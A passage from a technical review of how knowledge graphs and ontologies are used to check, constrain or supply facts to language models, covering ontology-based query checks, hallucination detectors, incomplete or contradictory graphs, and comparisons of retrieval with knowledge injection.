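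Orzechowski and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours the data-derived ontology. It comes from the same graph that the queries run on, so it can't flag any pattern that occurs there at least five times. The program that made the type swaps also chose them from this ontology's list of combinations, so nearly all the swaps produce patterns that the graph lacks. The ontology's lead came from swaps between distantly related items. For closely related ones, the gap was only 1.3 points and may be due to chance. The false-alarm result is therefore firmer than the error-detection result, although deriving the ontology from the queried graph affects both. A data-derived ontology would also accept any mistake that occurs in the graph at least five times.

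### Why correct answers raise flags

When the curated ontology's rules were switched on one group at a time, nearly all the false alarms on real answers came from the domain and range rules and from requiring the ontology to list every term. Checking only the classes named in a query flagged 3.1% of the wrong answers and 0.6% of the correct ones. Adding the domain and range rules raised these figures to 8.0% and 8.8%, and requiring the ontology to list every term raised them to 18.9% and 16.8%. The domain and range flags were right no more often than random ones. The rules about disjoint classes added no flags.

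The annotators also looked at 32 false alarms from the four public graphs and agreed that 17 came from terms missing from the ontology. Another 11 came from the closed-world reading, because the graph didn't record the class that a rule required.

Some published ontologies also contradict their own data. UniProt's ontology requires the values of one relation to be decimal numbers, but all 139 values are integers. It also allows only one value for each of five other relations. One of these has two values for 82 entries, and the other four have two values for a total of 3,859 citations. These are contradictions even under the open-world reading.

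The ontology of Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, omits four relations that the data uses between 15,032 and 90,295 times each. The check flagged 23–63% of the correct answers from the six models that gave enough of them to measure.

On a private graph with nearly a billion triples, 94.2% of the triples used a different identifier from the ontology's, mostly because of renamed terms. The curated check flagged 56–73% of the same six models' correct answers there. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms to the names in the data, that share rose to 70–85%, presumably because the check could now apply more of the ontology's rules that didn't fit the data.

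### Acting on a flag

Raising a flag does nothing by itself. In the UniProt test, each flag gave the model one more attempt. The message either named the broken rule or only said "Please re-check your answer". The counts for the generic message are estimates from the published percentages:

| Flags from | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology, rule named | 28 | 5 |
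| Curated ontology, generic message | about 20 | about 1 |
| Data-derived ontology | 3 | 1 |
| Model acting as judge | 40 | 83 |

With the curated ontology, retries fixed more answers than they spoiled. Five in six flags were false alarms, but the models usually kept their correct answers. The net gain was 23 answers out of 3,383, less than 1%, and each retry typically used about 66,000 tokens. Naming the broken rule fixed more answers than the generic message but also spoiled more. Orzechowski and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between the two messages, so much of the small benefit may come from asking the model to recheck its answer.

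The judge, which was the same model that had written the answer, was better than the curated ontology at finding errors but worse at correcting them. Given the question, the query, the results and the answer, it flagged 40.3% of the wrong answers and 16.2% of the correct ones. Of its flags, 31.3% were on wrong answers, which is clearly better than chance. It also caught all 41 of the changes of meaning that it was shown, which makes sense because it could compare the query with the question. But when the judge explained its objection, the model often abandoned a correct answer.

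Researchers have seen the same harm in systems that write queries for ordinary databases. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (2025) describes a repair method that regenerated every query and broke 8.1% of the correct ones. Another method repaired only queries that were likely to be wrong, fixing 78 and breaking four. As a safeguard, *SQLens* (2025) has a language model compare the original query with the revised one and keep the one that fits the question better. That would protect some correct answers if the model compares the queries well.

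Putting an ontology in the prompt can also help. Gemma-4-31B answered 15.7% of the UniProt questions correctly with no ontology, 44.4% with the curated one in its prompt and 52.7% with the data-derived one. Without an ontology in the prompt, no model gained more than 1.0 point from having its answers checked against the curated ontology and retrying. Across all seven models, accuracy was 2.1 points higher with the data-derived ontology in the prompt than with the curated one. Stronger models needed less help, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored between 95% and 96% with either ontology in its prompt or with none.

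Using the same ontology in the prompt and as the check seems wasteful. The curated check caught 14.3 percentage points fewer wrong answers when the prompt contained the curated ontology than when it contained the data-derived one, probably because a model given the rules writes queries that obey them, so its remaining errors are ones the rules can't detect. With the data-derived ontology in the prompt and the curated one as the check, a retry raised accuracy on UniProt by 1.0 point. On a graph about a company, the same setup lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, by 3.8 points.

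### Why earlier tests found large gains

These results seem to conflict with earlier reports. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, checked queries that GPT-4 wrote for an insurance database against rules such as the domain rule. The relation "sold by agent" runs from a policy to an agent, so a query that puts the agent first breaks this rule. When a query failed the check, their program sent GPT-4 a one-sentence description of the error and prompted it to rewrite the query, up to three times. If the query still failed, the system returned "unknown". Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 72.6%, and another 8% of answers were "unknown".

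Part of this gain comes from how they counted. The 42.9% includes only queries that passed the check on the first try and gave the right answer. It leaves out correct queries that the check wrongly flagged, though these count towards the final score if GPT-4 rewrote them correctly. In their previous test, which used the same prompt without the check, 54.2% of the answers were right, so the true gain is still large but probably closer to 18 points than to 30.

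Several differences could explain why the UniProt test found so little:

- **More errors to find.** If 45.8% of answers are wrong, as in the earlier insurance test, even a mediocre check will mostly flag wrong answers. Orzechowski and colleagues ran the six rules from the insurance study that concern the body of a query, and these flagged 34.8% of wrong answers and 22.1% of correct ones. Only 22% of those flags were right. With 45.8% of answers wrong, the same rates would make 57% of them right.
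- **An ontology that fits.** The insurance system translated the database into the ontology's own terms. A correct query would therefore rarely need a relation that the ontology lacked, which was the most common cause of false alarms in the other study.
- **Rules about the output.** About 30% of the rule violations in the insurance test had nothing to do with the meaning of the query. GPT-4 had returned the graph's internal identifiers instead of readable names, and the rules told it to fix that. In the UniProt test, identifiers were the expected output. With these two rules included, the check flagged 87.8% of the wrong answers and 90.2% of the correct ones.

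Allemang and Sequeda also treat classes as disjoint unless the ontology makes one a subclass of the other. They concede that OWL doesn't guarantee this. The assumption is reasonable for a company's own carefully built ontology, but riskier for a public one.

The UniProt study gives some evidence that checks help more when models make more errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 11.8% right on a set of 170 much harder, human-written questions. The curated check flagged 34.3% of the wrong answers and 11.7% of the correct ones, and its flags were right 8.7 percentage points more often than random flags. On similar questions about Rhea, though, the check did no better than chance.

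Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2025) also report favourable results in *SPARQL-LLM*. Their system is in public use for bioinformatics databases. It checks each query against a schema extracted from the data and gives the model up to about three chances to repair it. Accuracy fell when they removed the check, although worked examples and information about classes mattered more. The check also reports syntax errors and database failures to the model, so the drop doesn't show how much the schema rules contributed. In the UniProt comparison, the check flagged 5.5% of wrong answers and 6.5% of correct ones, which is no better than chance.

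The insurance result is good evidence that checks against a well-matched ontology can help a model that writes queries poorly, but it does little to show that a published ontology will help a model that is already right 85% of the time.

### Refusing invalid entries as the model makes them

A developer can also build the rules into the tools a model uses. *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that reads chemistry papers and adds their contents to a knowledge graph. A language model first reads the ontology and writes small programs, such as one that records a temperature. A second model reads the papers and can change the graph only by calling these programs.

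For example, a paper might state that chemists heated a mixture at "120 C". The model calls the temperature program with the value 120 and the unit "C". The program rejects the entry because the ontology doesn't allow that unit, and returns the allowed units, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The model tries again with "degree Celsius", and the program adds the temperature to the graph.

By contrast, *OntoLogX* (2025), a system for computer security logs, has the model write a whole graph before checking it. If the model can't produce a valid graph within the allowed number of attempts, the system saves an empty one. Both approaches can keep entries that break the tested rules out of the database, but checking each entry lets the model correct a mistake before building on it.

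Zhou and colleagues tested their system on 30 papers about metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-shaped molecules. Its overall F1 score was 0.826. They then switched off the feedback about broken rules:

| Information extracted | F1 with feedback | F1 without |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the chemical synthesis | 0.843 | 0.572 |
| Chemicals used | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| Building units of the molecules | 0.771 | 0.768 |
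| Measurements of the product | 0.788 | 0.788 |

Feedback made a big difference to the synthesis steps and almost none to anything else. Without it, the model more often left out step numbers, split steps unnecessarily or filled in default values. Some of the drop came from the scoring method. Fixed queries had to recover each record from the finished graph, so a true fact in the wrong form counted as missing. Feedback clearly improved the form and completeness of the records, but this test can't show how much it reduced false statements. The temperature program would also accept 210 degrees Celsius even if the model had misread that value from the paper.

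The study covers one ontology and one kind of paper. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare their system with one that applies the same rules to the finished graph, so it is unclear whether checking each entry works better.

### Invented identifiers in a factory

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) reports a more dramatic result from Siemens. A user asked about quality problems at a factory's bonding station, and the model searched the database for "BOND-1". The station's identifier was S4, so the search returned nothing. The model concluded that the station had no defects, although it had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

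In a controlled test, Chethan simulated six workplaces, including a drug factory and a warehouse, and asked Qwen3-32B 72 questions about them. When the model could enter any text as an identifier, it invented identifiers in 31 of the 72 cases (43%). When it had to choose from the identifiers in the ontology, it invented none and answered every question correctly.

As with constrained decoding, the method guarantees the zero, but the model could still have chosen the wrong station from the list. It never did, though five of the six workplaces had only six stations each and the questions were ordinary. Chethan says a plain list of allowed values would probably remove most of the invented identifiers. The ontology also adds information about each station, such as its possible defects and the regulations that apply to it, but the experiment didn't measure that benefit separately.

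Retrying after an empty result would also have caught many of these errors. According to the paper's text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers led to empty results, though its results table seems to count those 27 cases separately. A list is still better when one is available, because it prevents the error instead of detecting it and avoids confusing a mistyped name with a station that has no defects.

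### Learning to recognise errors

Fixed rules can't detect when a well-formed query or answer addresses the wrong question. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, trained a detector called LUCID to find such errors in systems that place triples in the prompt. In one of their examples, a user asks which business conference PLS Inc sponsors. The triples show that PLS Inc sponsors several events and that MarketMakers is a business conference. The model answers "Dealmakers Expo" because the name sounds like a business conference.

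LUCID works in four steps:

1. It measures how much attention the model paid to each entity and relation in the triples while writing its answer, in every layer.
2. It measures how similar each relation's name is to the question.
3. It attaches these numbers to the entities and relations of the small graph that the triples form.
4. A graph neural network combines them into a probability that the answer contains a hallucination.

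To train and test LUCID, Zhu and colleagues had annotators label the answers of three question-answering systems. On average, 29.65% of the answers contained at least one statement that was false or conflicted with the supplied triples. They trained LUCID on one system's answers to one set of questions, then tested it on all three systems' answers to three other sets, for nine tests in total.

The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. LUCID's reported AUC was between 0.72 and 0.81. The curated UniProt check would have an AUC of about 0.51 and the model acting as judge 0.62, although those figures come from different questions.

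LUCID had the best average of three measures in all nine tests, but its lead over the best of the 15 other methods was often small. Some beat it on individual measures, such as a tool called TruLens, which had an AUC of 0.820 on one test where LUCID had 0.805. LUCID's verdicts were right about 73% of the time on average, while a program that called every answer correct would be right about 70% of the time. This comparison is slightly unfair to LUCID, because its threshold balances missed errors against false alarms instead of maximising accuracy, but LUCID clearly can't certify any individual answer as true.

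Replacing the attention scores with random numbers hurt LUCID's results the most. The tests of SR-KI suggested that high attention to a triple doesn't prove the model used it, but the overall pattern of attention does seem to carry information about errors. LUCID can't be used with most commercial models because it needs these scores, and someone has to label answers to train it.

LUCID is more useful for deciding which answers to send to a stronger model. Zhu and colleagues had the small model Qwen2.5-7B answer every question and sent only the doubtful cases to the larger Qwen3-235B. Averaged over the nine tests, accuracy was 61.1% for the small model, 69.4% for the large one and 68.5% for the combination, which cost 55% less than using the large model throughout. LUCID therefore closed almost 90% of the gap between the models. Sending on the same number of questions at random would have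 closed only about 45%, if cost is a fair guide to how many were sent. False alarms also do less harm here than when a model has to revise its own answer, because the question goes to a model that is more likely to get it right.

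## What happens when the graph is incomplete, outdated or wrong?

Many of the false alarms in the UniProt test occurred because the graph or its ontology lacked a fact or term. Such gaps, as well as errors, affect every method that takes the graph as its standard, whether the graph supplies vectors, permitted words or rules.

### How much is missing?

Razniewski and colleagues measure a graph's completeness for a given question by recall, the number of matching facts in the graph divided by the number that are true in the world. Their example graph has one of Marie Curie's three citizenships, so its recall for her citizenships is 1/3. For most questions nobody knows how many matching facts are true, and for a relation like "hobby" that number isn't well defined.

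Researchers therefore look for gaps indirectly. *Wikidata as a seed for Web Extraction* (2024) found 223,281 Wikidata entries linked to the music database MusicBrainz, of which 65,074 (29%) had no value for "sex or gender". Some of these are probably bands, which don't have a sex or gender. The paper estimates that a program could add about 7.5 million facts to Wikidata from just 54 websites.

The gaps are also uneven. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026) compared Wikidata's entries for oil paintings and classed 48% of the Brazilian ones as stubs, but none of the French ones.

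*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a graph of rare diseases built from 2,011 research abstracts. An automated count found only 60% of the features on a clinical checklist in the graph. The paper estimates that only 5–10% were actually missing, mostly treatment details such as doses. If so, the count failed to recognise most of the features it reported as missing.

### Deleting facts on purpose

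Dolci, Jovanovik and Hose point out in *Towards LLM-KG Symbiosis for Reducing Factual Hallucinations* that tests of graph-based systems usually assume that the graph contains the answer. Xu, He and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *Generate-on-Graph*. For 1,000 questions each from CWQ and WebQSP, they deleted each triple on the path to the answer with a fixed probability. If that probability is 40%, a path of two triples has only a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of surviving intact.

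Their own system, also called Generate-on-Graph, searches the graph step by step. When it finds no answer, the language model proposes the missing triple from memory and then checks its own proposal. The table shows how often each system's top answer was correct with the complete graph and with 40% of the needed triples deleted:

| System | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| ChatKBQA (writes a query) | 76.5 → 39.3 | 78.1 → 49.5 |
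| RoG (looks up paths) | 66.1 → 54.2 | 88.6 → 78.2 |
| ToG with GPT-3.5 (explores the graph) | 47.2 → 37.9 | 76.9 → 63.4 |
| Generate-on-Graph with GPT-3.5 | 55.7 → 44.3 | 78.7 → 66.6 |
| Generate-on-Graph with GPT-4 | 75.2 → 60.4 | 84.4 → 80.3 |

ChatKBQA lost the most because it writes its query without looking at the graph. If the triple giving Cupertino's time zone is missing, its query returns nothing, even if the graph shows that Cupertino is in California.

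Generate-on-Graph did worse with a badly damaged graph than with none. Using GPT-3.5, it scored 34.4 on CWQ and 56.5 on WebQSP with 80% of the needed triples deleted, compared with 38.8 and 62.6 with no graph. Even with 40% deleted, its CWQ score was slightly below the 45.4 that GPT-3.5 reached by answering several times without a graph and taking the most common answer. The step that fills gaps from the model's memory also contributed little, raising the CWQ score from 48.6 to 50.6 with another model, Qwen-1.5.

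*Explore-over-Graph* (2026) predicts missing links with knowledge-graph embeddings. Removing this step lowered its accuracy on WebQSP, even when the graph was complete. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as more triples went missing, and the paper suggests that it depends on which triples are missing as well as how many.

*MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions after removing about 30% of the triples supplied with each question. Random removal lowered F1 by 1.9 to 12.1 points, while removing the triples nearest the answer lowered it by 10.3 to 21.3. Removing other triples around the entity in the question usually did little harm, and some systems improved. When the triples near the answers were removed, the four plain language models lost 30.2 points on questions with several answers and 14.4 on questions with one.

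The share of facts missing from a graph is a poor guide to the damage. The graph around MyBank could lack dozens of addresses and founding dates without affecting the answer about control, but losing the one triple that places BetaCorp above AlphaCorp would bring back the original wrong answer.

### Strict limits and loose ones

When the graph has gaps, a strict constraint, such as a decoding tree, rejects true answers that the graph lacks. Loosening the constraint lets the model supply the missing facts, but also lets it make up false ones.

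Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, measured both sides. Their system, TGComplete, looks for Wikipedia passages when it reaches a gap. It adds a triple only if the passages seem to support it and it doesn't contradict a relation that allows one value, and otherwise it leaves the gap open. Generate-on-Graph adds every triple it settles on. With 40% of the needed triples deleted and the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

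| | Triples added | Exact match with a deleted triple | Rejected triples that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ, Generate-on-Graph | 507 | 2.6% | – |
| CWQ, TGComplete | 158 | 15.2% | 24.4% |
| WebQSP, Generate-on-Graph | 370 | 13.5% | – |
| WebQSP, TGComplete | 257 | 21.4% | 50.2% |

The last two columns can't be on the same scale, or the filter would be discarding better triples than it kept. The paper's broader definition of "correct" includes triples still in the graph, which may explain the difference. An added triple can also be true without matching a deleted one, so the low percentages don't mean all the rest were false. The table still shows a drawback on each side.

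Textual evidence was a weak test of whether an addition was correct. Between 76% and 96% of the correct additions had no supporting passage in a collection of 6,040 Wikipedia articles. For Generate-on-Graph on CWQ, a first search found support for 4% of the correct additions and 4% of the incorrect ones, so using support to distinguish them was no better than chance. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) also searched Wikipedia for sentences matching Freebase triples and found none for many of them. This kind of check is useful for tracing where a fact came from, but it can't establish that an unsupported fact is wrong.

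The choice between strict and loose gap-filling made no detectable difference to the final answers. On CWQ, Generate-on-Graph answered 39.3% of questions correctly and TGComplete 38.3%. Kang and colleagues traced Generate-on-Graph's correct answers and found that 95–97% didn't depend on any unsupported addition, because either the remaining graph already led to the answer or the model supplied it directly. On 200 questions that need recent facts, the two systems were also close, at 13.5% and 14.5%. The case for filling gaps freely therefore looks weak, especially if the system saves the new triples for later use.

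### When the graph and the model disagree

A wrong triple can do more harm than a missing one, because the model may repeat it. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 125 questions with 50 Wikidata triples each. In one condition, the triples belonged to a different question. The scores are F1, from 0 to 1:

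| Triples in the prompt | Told to use only these facts | Free to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| From another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | 0.299 |

(The last figure comes from a slightly different instruction.) Nearly all of the 0.231 score came from the models' memory. With the wrong triples, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. Questions about a private ownership graph would be like the second group, since the model can't answer them from memory. GPT-5 did slightly better with the wrong triples than with none, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027.

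An F1 near zero can mean that a model answered falsely or that it declined to answer. Canedo attributes the F1 of 0.005 to models declining to answer, which is the right response to irrelevant facts. Irrelevant triples did no measurable harm when the triples leading to the answer were also present.

A plausible false triple, such as one naming GammaCorp as AlphaCorp's controller, gives the model much less reason to refuse. Canedo cites an experiment in which adversarial triples cut RoG's F1 from 70% to 38%. In another, models followed retrieved text over their own knowledge about 60% of the time, but in a third, they mostly relied on their own knowledge for popular entities.

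Which source should win depends on how reliable each is for the kind of fact in question. Suppose the graph is right with probability g and the model with probability m, their errors are independent, and at most one of two conflicting answers can be true. The odds in favour of the graph are then

g(1 − m) : m(1 − g)

For company ownership, the graph's accuracy g might be 0.95 and the model's accuracy m might be 0.6. When the two disagree, the odds are 0.38 to 0.03, so the graph is about 13 times as likely to be right. For the capital of France, m might be 0.99, and the model would be about five times as likely to be right as the same graph. The system should use the graph's answer whenever g is greater than m.

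When the graph and the model disagree, the graph is generally the better source for private facts, obscure entities and anything that changed after the model's training, provided that someone keeps the graph up to date. The model is generally the better source for famous, stable facts, and when a triple breaks a reliable rule. If the graph merely lacks a fact, there is no conflict, and the model's answer should count as unconfirmed.

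An outdated triple often records something that was once true but omits the dates when it was true. Wikidata lets editors attach start and end times to a statement, so a program can tell a former controller from the current one instead of treating the two statements as a contradiction.

### What databases do with contradictions

Database researchers have a way to use contradictory data without deciding which entry is wrong. Suppose a person may have only one birthplace, but the graph gives both Dublin and Cork. A minimal repair deletes no more than is needed to restore consistency, so this graph has two minimal repairs, one that deletes Dublin and one that deletes Cork.

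Consistent query answering returns only what is true in every minimal repair. It would exclude "Born in Dublin", which is true in one repair and false in the other, but return "Born in Ireland", which is true in both, assuming the graph places both cities in Ireland. It would also still return BetaCorp as MyBank's ultimate controller if one source gave AlphaCorp's stake as 40% and another gave 35%, because AlphaCorp and the companies under it would hold 75.5% in one repair and 70.5% in the other.

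Repairs multiply quickly. With 20 independent conflicts of this kind, each offering two choices, there are

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

minimal repairs. A program can often avoid listing them by rewriting the query. To find out whether someone was born in Ireland, it asks whether the graph gives at least one birthplace for that person and whether every birthplace it gives is in Ireland. This query runs on the unrepaired graph and gives the same result as checking all the repairs. Such a rewriting exists for some kinds of query and rule, but not for all.

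A consistent answer can still be false. If the person was born in Boston, both triples are wrong, and so is "born in Ireland".

Mousavi and Termehchy would like to apply these ideas to language models, but a model doesn't store birthplaces in a list from which one can be deleted. Researchers can edit weights to change a single fact, but doing this for every fact that breaks a rule could take a very long time, and there may be many possible repairs. It is also unclear what "minimal" should mean, since a small change to the weights can alter many answers. Mousavi and Termehchy hypothesize that a model may represent a rule in one place, which would allow a single edit to correct many facts.

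Rewriting the question is also less reliable with a model than with a database. A database returns exactly what a rewritten query specifies, but nobody can be sure how a model will respond to one. One proposal is to explain the rules to the model step by step in the prompt, which may help but guarantees nothing. A developer could also collect several answers from the model and keep only what they all imply. But a few samples, unlike a set of repairs, may miss some of the model's conflicting beliefs.

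### Finding the right entity

Before a system can apply any constraint, it has to match the words in the question to an entity in the graph, a step called entity linking. If it wrongly matches "Beta Corp" to Beta Corp Spa, a decoding tree will contain only true paths from the wrong company. A rule check won't detect the error, because both entities are companies. If linking succeeds 90% of the time and errors are independent, both links in a question that names two entities will be right about 81% of the time.

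Specialised vocabulary makes this harder. In the rare-disease graph, the difference between the apparent gap and the true one suggests that matching failed for about 30–35 of every 100 checklist features. This figure relies on one paper's estimate of the true gap and a fairly crude matching method, so it is not a typical rate for medical entity linking.

*Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) combines a biomedical graph with language models to predict how cells respond to interventions. In one test, many genes were missing from the graph or had identifiers that couldn't be matched safely. The paper leaves these genes unlinked and tells the model to treat the missing connections as unknown. This is safer than forcing a match, but it gives the model less information.

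Failing to link an entity to the graph can do more harm than a missing fact because it cuts off everything the graph contains about that entity. *Cross-Domain Feature Expansion for Tabular Medical Data via Knowledge Graphs Injection* (2026) found something similar when filling in tables of medical data. Deleting up to half of the graph's edges barely changed the prediction error. Deleting 5–10% of its entities did little harm, but deleting 20% or more raised the error noticeably, by up to about 14%.

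### What an update costs

Suppose AlphaCorp's stake in MyBank changes. The work required depends on where the system keeps the fact:

| Where the fact is | What a developer has to redo |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Train or edit the model again, then check that it still gets other facts right |
| Entity vectors | Recompute the vectors involved, keeping the rest fixed so that the projection layer still fits |
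| Attention entries | Encode the new triple and replace one knowledge token |
| Decoding tree | Rebuild the affected paths, or nothing if the system builds a new tree for each question |

Some methods have more trouble with new entities than with changed facts. Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs*, notes that embeddings stored in a fixed table need expensive retraining to cover an entity that wasn't in the graph. This matters in medicine, where graphs often lack the interactions of newly introduced drugs (*K-Paths*, 2025). Decoding trees and KBLaM's encoder, by contrast, can handle a new name immediately.

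Replacing one triple doesn't update any conclusions stored alongside it, such as who ultimately controls each company, so a program has to recalculate them.

Extracting the graph from text in the first place can take longer than any of this. Kang and colleagues needed about 28 hours, or about 17 seconds per article, to index their 6,040 Wikipedia articles for HippoRAG, which uses a language model to extract triples. That speed is manageable for a few changed pages but slow for a large collection.

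### Graphs written by language models

Language models can also write a graph from memory. To build the graph in *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), a program asked GPT-4.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the entities in those facts, and so on for ten rounds. This produced 100 million triples for about $14,000. In a manual check of 100 triples, 75% were correct, 14% were incorrect, and the rest were impossible to decide. An automated check of 1,000 triples rated 19.5% incorrect.

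*GPTKB 2.0* (2026) describes the next version, a much more accurate graph of 38 million triples. Human checkers judged 94.5% of a sample of 200 triples to be true and 2% false, while an automated check of 1,000 found 92.8% true and 0.5% false. At these rates, the full graph would contain about 190,000 to 760,000 false triples. Building it also requires determining when two mentions refer to the same thing, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports a precision above 90% for this step.

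These figures look far better than the 3–14% for triples that Generate-on-Graph added to fill gaps. Part of the difference comes from that test's stricter scoring and smaller model. But GPTKB also lets the model choose which facts to write down, whereas filling a gap in a graph requires one particular fact, whether or not the model knows it. A high score for a whole machine-built graph is therefore weak evidence that a model can supply the facts missing from a human-built one.

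Language models can also write the ontology. Soares and Wassermann (2026), in *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models*, had experts assess 20 class hierarchies that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written in 2024 about Brazil's coastal waters. None was fully satisfactory without changes. The results also depended on details as trivial as capitalization. GPT-3.5 produced five concepts from "coastal ecosystems", but 18 and 20 in two runs from "Coastal ecosystems". Current models are much stronger, but the three ontologies that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for UniProt from the same instructions also varied widely.

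Errors in such a graph matter more when a system uses it as a constraint. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), the paper on the first GPTKB, shows an entry for the cartoonist Jorge Cham that is mostly correct but includes an invented spouse. In ordinary conversation, a model might make that mistake once and give a different answer the next time. In a decoding tree, the invented name would be the only permitted answer, and a check that allows one spouse per person would flag the real spouse as an error. If the same model then answered questions about Cham, its agreement with the graph would not show that the answers were correct, because the same mistake could have produced both.

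## Does building the graph into the model work better than letting it look facts up?

A developer with a reliable graph can keep it in a database instead of building it into the model. A program then copies the facts relevant to each question into the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

### How lookup works

The most common version searches text. A program cuts documents into passages, turns each into a vector and picks the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. For a question about MyBank, it might find a paragraph listing the bank's shareholders. It could easily miss a passage about who controls AlphaCorp, because that passage may not resemble the question.

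A graph search starts from MyBank's entry and copies the surrounding triples into the prompt. Following one link retrieves the four shareholders, and following a second also retrieves their controllers, along with many irrelevant facts.

An agent looks things up over several steps. The model requests MyBank's shareholders, reads the result, requests each shareholder's controller, and stops when it has enough to answer. It could also call a program that applies the control rule, so it doesn't have to add up the stakes itself. But these steps take a lot of compute. According to *Foresight-over-Graph*, the agent ToG averages 22.6 calls and about 9,700 tokens per CWQ question.

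### The case for each approach

Building the graph into the model saves tokens because the facts don't have to be in the prompt. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* that the facts about a typical film in a small film graph take up only 60 tokens, but they expect industrial graphs to require hundreds or thousands per question. Searching for information can cost more than reading it. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of agents that work with collections of documents, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $3.42 to $4.36 per task when it had to search and $1.05 when the prompt already contained the right documents.

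Injection can also preserve the graph's structure, which the model otherwise has to reconstruct from a list of triples. Only constrained decoding provides a guarantee, although supporters of injection cite stronger guarantees as one of its advantages.

Lookup needs no retraining when a fact changes, and a reader can inspect the triples behind an answer. Lookup also works with closed models because it only requires access to the prompt. It adds delay and engineering work, as *RING* (2026) points out, but the memory that KBLaM and SR-KI need also grows with the number of facts.

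### What a systematic review found

Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference*, searched three academic databases in December 2024. They found 103 papers and analysed nine in depth. Almost all of these used methods that put facts from a graph into the prompt, so the review can't show whether building the graph into the model works better.

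The review reports relative gains of 4% to 320% over the same model without a graph. The 320% gain was on two-link questions in MetaQA, where the score rose from about 24 to 99. A 12% gain on another test, WebQuestions, was about 6 points.

The results are also hard to compare because the papers used different models, benchmarks and measures. Three of the papers tested GPT-3.5 on WebQSP, but their published gains imply different baseline scores without a graph, of about 61, 64 and 76. Differences in prompts or scoring could explain this, but the papers don't describe in detail how they turned outputs into scores. No gain is listed for two of the nine papers.

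Wagner and colleagues found that the papers they reviewed hardly discussed drawbacks other than cost and difficulty choosing the right links. Most papers also ignored the problem of names that don't exactly match the graph's entries. None of the graphs used formal logic, so the review provides no evidence about ontologies or logical rules. Its evidence for reduced hallucination is mainly higher benchmark scores.

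### Direct comparisons

Few studies compare injection and lookup with the same model, facts and questions, and most of those use small models. The closest is by Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, whose system is a hybrid. They train a model to query the graph while it writes:

1. The model writes a special token for a relation, followed by the name of an entity.
2. A program pauses the model, matches the name to the graph and looks up the triple.
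3. The program inserts the answer and a short description of it into the text, and the model continues.

If the lookup fails, the program inserts a failure marker and the model answers from what it learned in training. The model can't misquote the inserted answer, but it can query the wrong relation. On YAGO, it chose the right one 87–91% of the time. When a relation has several answers, the program picks one at random, so a query for MyBank's shareholders would return only one of the four.

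Crespin and colleagues compared this with placing the triples around the entity in the prompt of the same Qwen3 models. PopQA asks about little-known entities, and FActScore checks each claim in a longer text:

| Test and model size | No graph | Triples in prompt | KARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, 0.6 billion parameters | 16.4 | 54.5 | 78.6 |
| PopQA, 8 billion | 27.3 | 58.7 | 80.6 |
| FActScore, 0.6 billion | 22.8 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
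| FActScore, 8 billion | 26.4 | 58.2 | 57.3 |

KARLA's large lead on PopQA came from the graph, since its score fell to roughly the original model's when every query failed. The paper's text reports that KARLA also did better on FActScore, but in its table the prompt version scores slightly higher at three of four model sizes.

KARLA had one advantage in this comparison, since its models were trained on about 37,000 paragraphs of example queries, while the others had no training in reading triples. KARLA also depends on short descriptions of the entities in the prompt. Without them, its lead on PopQA shrank to between 1.5 and 11 points, and it fell 18 to 29 points behind on FActScore.

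In a second experiment, Crespin and colleagues gave 400 entities the facts of others of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population. KARLA gave the new answer 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the triples were put in the prompt. The prompt version did worst on the most popular entities (77.8%), where what the model learned in training interferes most with the text. Fine-tuning the new facts into the model took hundreds of training steps to approach acceptable accuracy. KARLA's advantage therefore comes from training the model to look up facts rather than storing them in it.

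### Constraints, vectors and weights against text

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, offer a comparison of constrained decoding with agents. They wrote new questions from Wikidata and tested several systems on 1,079 of them, with GPT-4o as the main model:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 54.2% |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning | 59.0% |
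| ToG (agent) | 59.9% |
| PoG (another agent) | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o given exactly the triples it needs | 84.9% |

The differences between the constrained system and the agents are small enough to be due to chance. All three gained only 5 or 6 points over GPT-4o alone, while supplying the right triples added about 31. On these questions, finding the relevant facts mattered far more than how the system supplied them.

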